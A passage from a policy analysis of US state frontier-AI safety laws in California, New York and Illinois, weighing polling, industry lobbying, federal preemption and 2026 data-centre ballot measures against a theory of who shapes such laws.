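The best guide to what Californians wanted at the time is the Carnegie California survey, taken in the weeks around Wiener's rewrite. More than three-quarters wanted mandatory safety tests and a detailed safety plan. SB 53 requires the plan but leaves the choice of tests to the labs. Support for such rules doesn't seem to have fallen since. In an advocacy poll by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), 56 per cent of voters in the district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk.

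### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began much closer to SB 1047. It originally barred a lab from releasing a model if the lab's own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The Legislature passed the bill in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*.

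A poll of 1,002 registered voters that May had found 84 per cent in favour and 8 per cent against. The pollster published the results as sponsored content in *NEW POLL* (Shelter 2025). His summary of the bill leaves out the costs, as David Binder Research's description of SB 1047 did. If respondents read something similar, the 84 per cent backed the bill before hearing the other side. He also reported that 64 per cent would be more likely to vote for a candidate who backed the bill and 4 per cent less likely. That advantage is even harder to take literally than the one the AI Policy Institute had found for SB 1047.

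In New York, a governor can ask for amendments to a bill that has already passed. Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to send back a draft that replaced the whole RAISE Act with text taken almost word for word from SB 53 (Route Fifty, *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, 2025). Legislators at first thought the draft too weak to accept. They then negotiated a handful of stronger terms back in (City & State, 2025), and Hochul signed the bill in December.

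The final law gives labs 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of the time California allows, and creates a state office to monitor AI development. But the maximum fines fell by 90 per cent, to $1 million and $3 million, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The new text is modelled on SB 53, which does not ban risky releases. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The San Francisco Public Press reported that OpenAI and an industry-funded political committee had lobbied Hochul to align the bill with SB 53, and she then proposed almost exactly that. This is probably the closest match in this story between a company's request and a governor's action. But Hochul could also have wanted uniform rules for her own reasons. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, praised the alignment for reducing the patchwork of state laws, an argument that appeals to many people with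 no stake in an AI company.

### Illinois

Illinois legislators considered two rival bills in the spring of 2026. One, SB 3444, would have shielded frontier labs from liability for catastrophes, including ones that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. OpenAI backed it and Anthropic opposed it, according to Fortune (2026). The Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that wanted stronger rules, said that 90 per cent of people in its Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability (reproduced in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill*, 2026). Hardly anyone would agree to such an exemption for any industry, so the figure is weak evidence of support for a particular safety law.

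OpenAI's position caused an outcry. In May its representative told the state Senate that the company did not support the liability shield and had testified for the bill because of its other provisions. By then OpenAI had joined Anthropic in endorsing the stronger bill, SB 315, according to a Transformer report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 followed the California and New York laws but added a yearly independent audit of each large lab. New York's bill had originally included audits too, but lost them because of industry opposition. TechNet, NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and other trade groups tried to remove them in Illinois as well, arguing that there were no agreed standards to audit against. Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network,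 another industry group, said no company in the country was accredited to audit frontier models. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, answered that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, and legislators kept the audits.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the trade groups' objection weak because audits would not begin until 2028 and would check only whether a lab had followed its own framework. But a lab that promises little can pass such an audit easily. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, conceded that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky.

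The first version of the bill, described in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), would also have made large chatbot companies publish child-protection plans. Later amendments clarified who could be an auditor and how to protect confidential information, to address concerns from Senate Republicans, a state agency, Anthropic and the Secure AI Project itself. Legislators also delayed the law's main duties by a year and made clear that private citizens could not sue under it, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026). The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0.

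Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but labs don't have to publish frameworks or hire auditors until 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its fines match those in New York's law. Of the three laws, only California's was in force in December 2026.

Massachusetts may be next. In July, GBH (2026) reported that three-quarters of voters there favoured a commission to help regulate AI companies. The state Senate was due to debate one that week, along with safety frameworks for major developers.

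### Federal preemption and the sponsors' doubts

Congress could still override these state laws through federal preemption. The first serious attempt, a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025, failed when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In a poll Common Sense Media published during the debate, 59 per cent of voters opposed the ban, and even Republicans opposed it by 50 per cent to 31.

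President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 creating an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, according to Beecher Local's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* (2026). The order also threatened to withhold broadband money from states that did not comply. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so only the courts or Congress could overturn these laws. In Congress, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were working on a bill to limit state AI laws. Illinois enacted its law despite the administration's opposition. In July 2026 Levi and colleagues, who advise companies, were telling labs to prepare for it alongside the California and New York laws.

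Federal inaction seems to have made the labs more willing to accept state laws, provided those laws matched one another. OpenAI told Illinois senators that aligned laws in three large states could create a "de facto national direction of travel" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Illinois legislators estimated that the three states made up about 40 per cent of the American AI market.

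The sponsors of these laws don't think the laws are enough. On 3 September 2026, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called theirs the three strongest state laws of their kind. None of the three gives a state the power to make a lab slow down. The five legislators, including Wiener, wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. They proposed an agreement among the labs, a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", to add to government action because AI was advancing faster than governments could respond.

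### When voters decided directly

On 3 November 2026, local ballot measures let voters decide a different AI question, whether to restrict the building of data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cited a CNBC count of 41 such measures in 10 states. The industry lost almost all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B.

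These votes were about the local effects of data centres, mainly on electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and not about model safety. Somebody who voted against a data centre may have had no opinion on safety frameworks. The people affected were also unusually well placed to organise, because a new data centre can do a lot of harm to each nearby household, which made the neighbours a concentrated interest.

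The results do show that support for restraining AI companies can survive a real vote, which Proposition 37 had given some reason to doubt. A poll also found support for an Illinois bill to regulate data centres. WAND reported that nearly 70 per cent of likely voters supported the bill after a brief description and 75 per cent after hearing more, though the details probably came from the bill's supporters. Access to a governor matters much less when voters care about an issue and decide it themselves.

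### Who decides whether, and who decides what

New York fits the theory best. The Legislature passed a popular bill, but the governor signed a law with the same name and mostly the text OpenAI had asked for. SB 53 fits nearly as well.

The industry obtained amendments to SB 1047 and both houses passed it, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 even though a majority of voters supported it. This suggests that public support is not what gets such laws enacted.

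The other half of the theory fits Illinois poorly. The trade groups fought hardest over the audits, which were part of the bill's content, and they lost. The theory fits better if only the frontier labs count as the industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the bill with audits in it. But OpenAI had first supported a bill with a liability shield and gave up the shield after public criticism, so people outside the industry evidently had some effect on content too.

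A more basic problem with the claim about public opinion is that support was nearly the same for each bill, so it can't explain why one failed and three succeeded. Apart from the Chamber poll, every survey of these bills, or of the ideas behind them, found a clear majority in favour. Public support might still have been necessary for a bill to succeed, but testing that would take an unpopular frontier AI bill, and no legislature seems to have passed one.

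The largest labs' positions did vary, and they match the outcomes. Google, Meta and OpenAI openly fought the only one of the four bills that failed. This is weak evidence, though, because if exactly one bill was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance that it would be the one the labs opposed most. The labs also objected less to SB 53 because it required less of them, so its milder terms may explain both their acceptance and Newsom's signature.

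Differences in procedure make it hard to separate whether a bill becomes law from what the law contains. Hochul could demand changes to a bill that had already passed, while Newsom in September 2024 could only accept or reject SB 1047 as written. With her powers, he might have signed a weaker SB 1047, and people would now describe it as diluted rather than defeated. Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act if she had been unable to demand changes.

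By 2026, Americans had also become more worried about AI. The federal government had turned against state rules, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which weakened the argument for leaving the matter to Washington. The European Union's AI Act had begun to require labs to disclose their safety plans to regulators, so writing one for California added little burden. The danger had become easier to illustrate. At the Illinois signing, Didech could point to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous a cyberweapon to release to the public.

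The industry was also spending far more, including through new super PACs. AI and cryptocurrency companies put more than $39 million into California politics in 2025, according to *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*, a CalMatters analysis in Piedmont Exedra. Meta alone moved $20 million into a committee to support candidates who wanted fewer AI rules. California still enacted its first frontier AI law that year. This doesn't mean the spending had no effect, since companies tend to spend most when they expect regulation, and some of the money may have won them milder terms.
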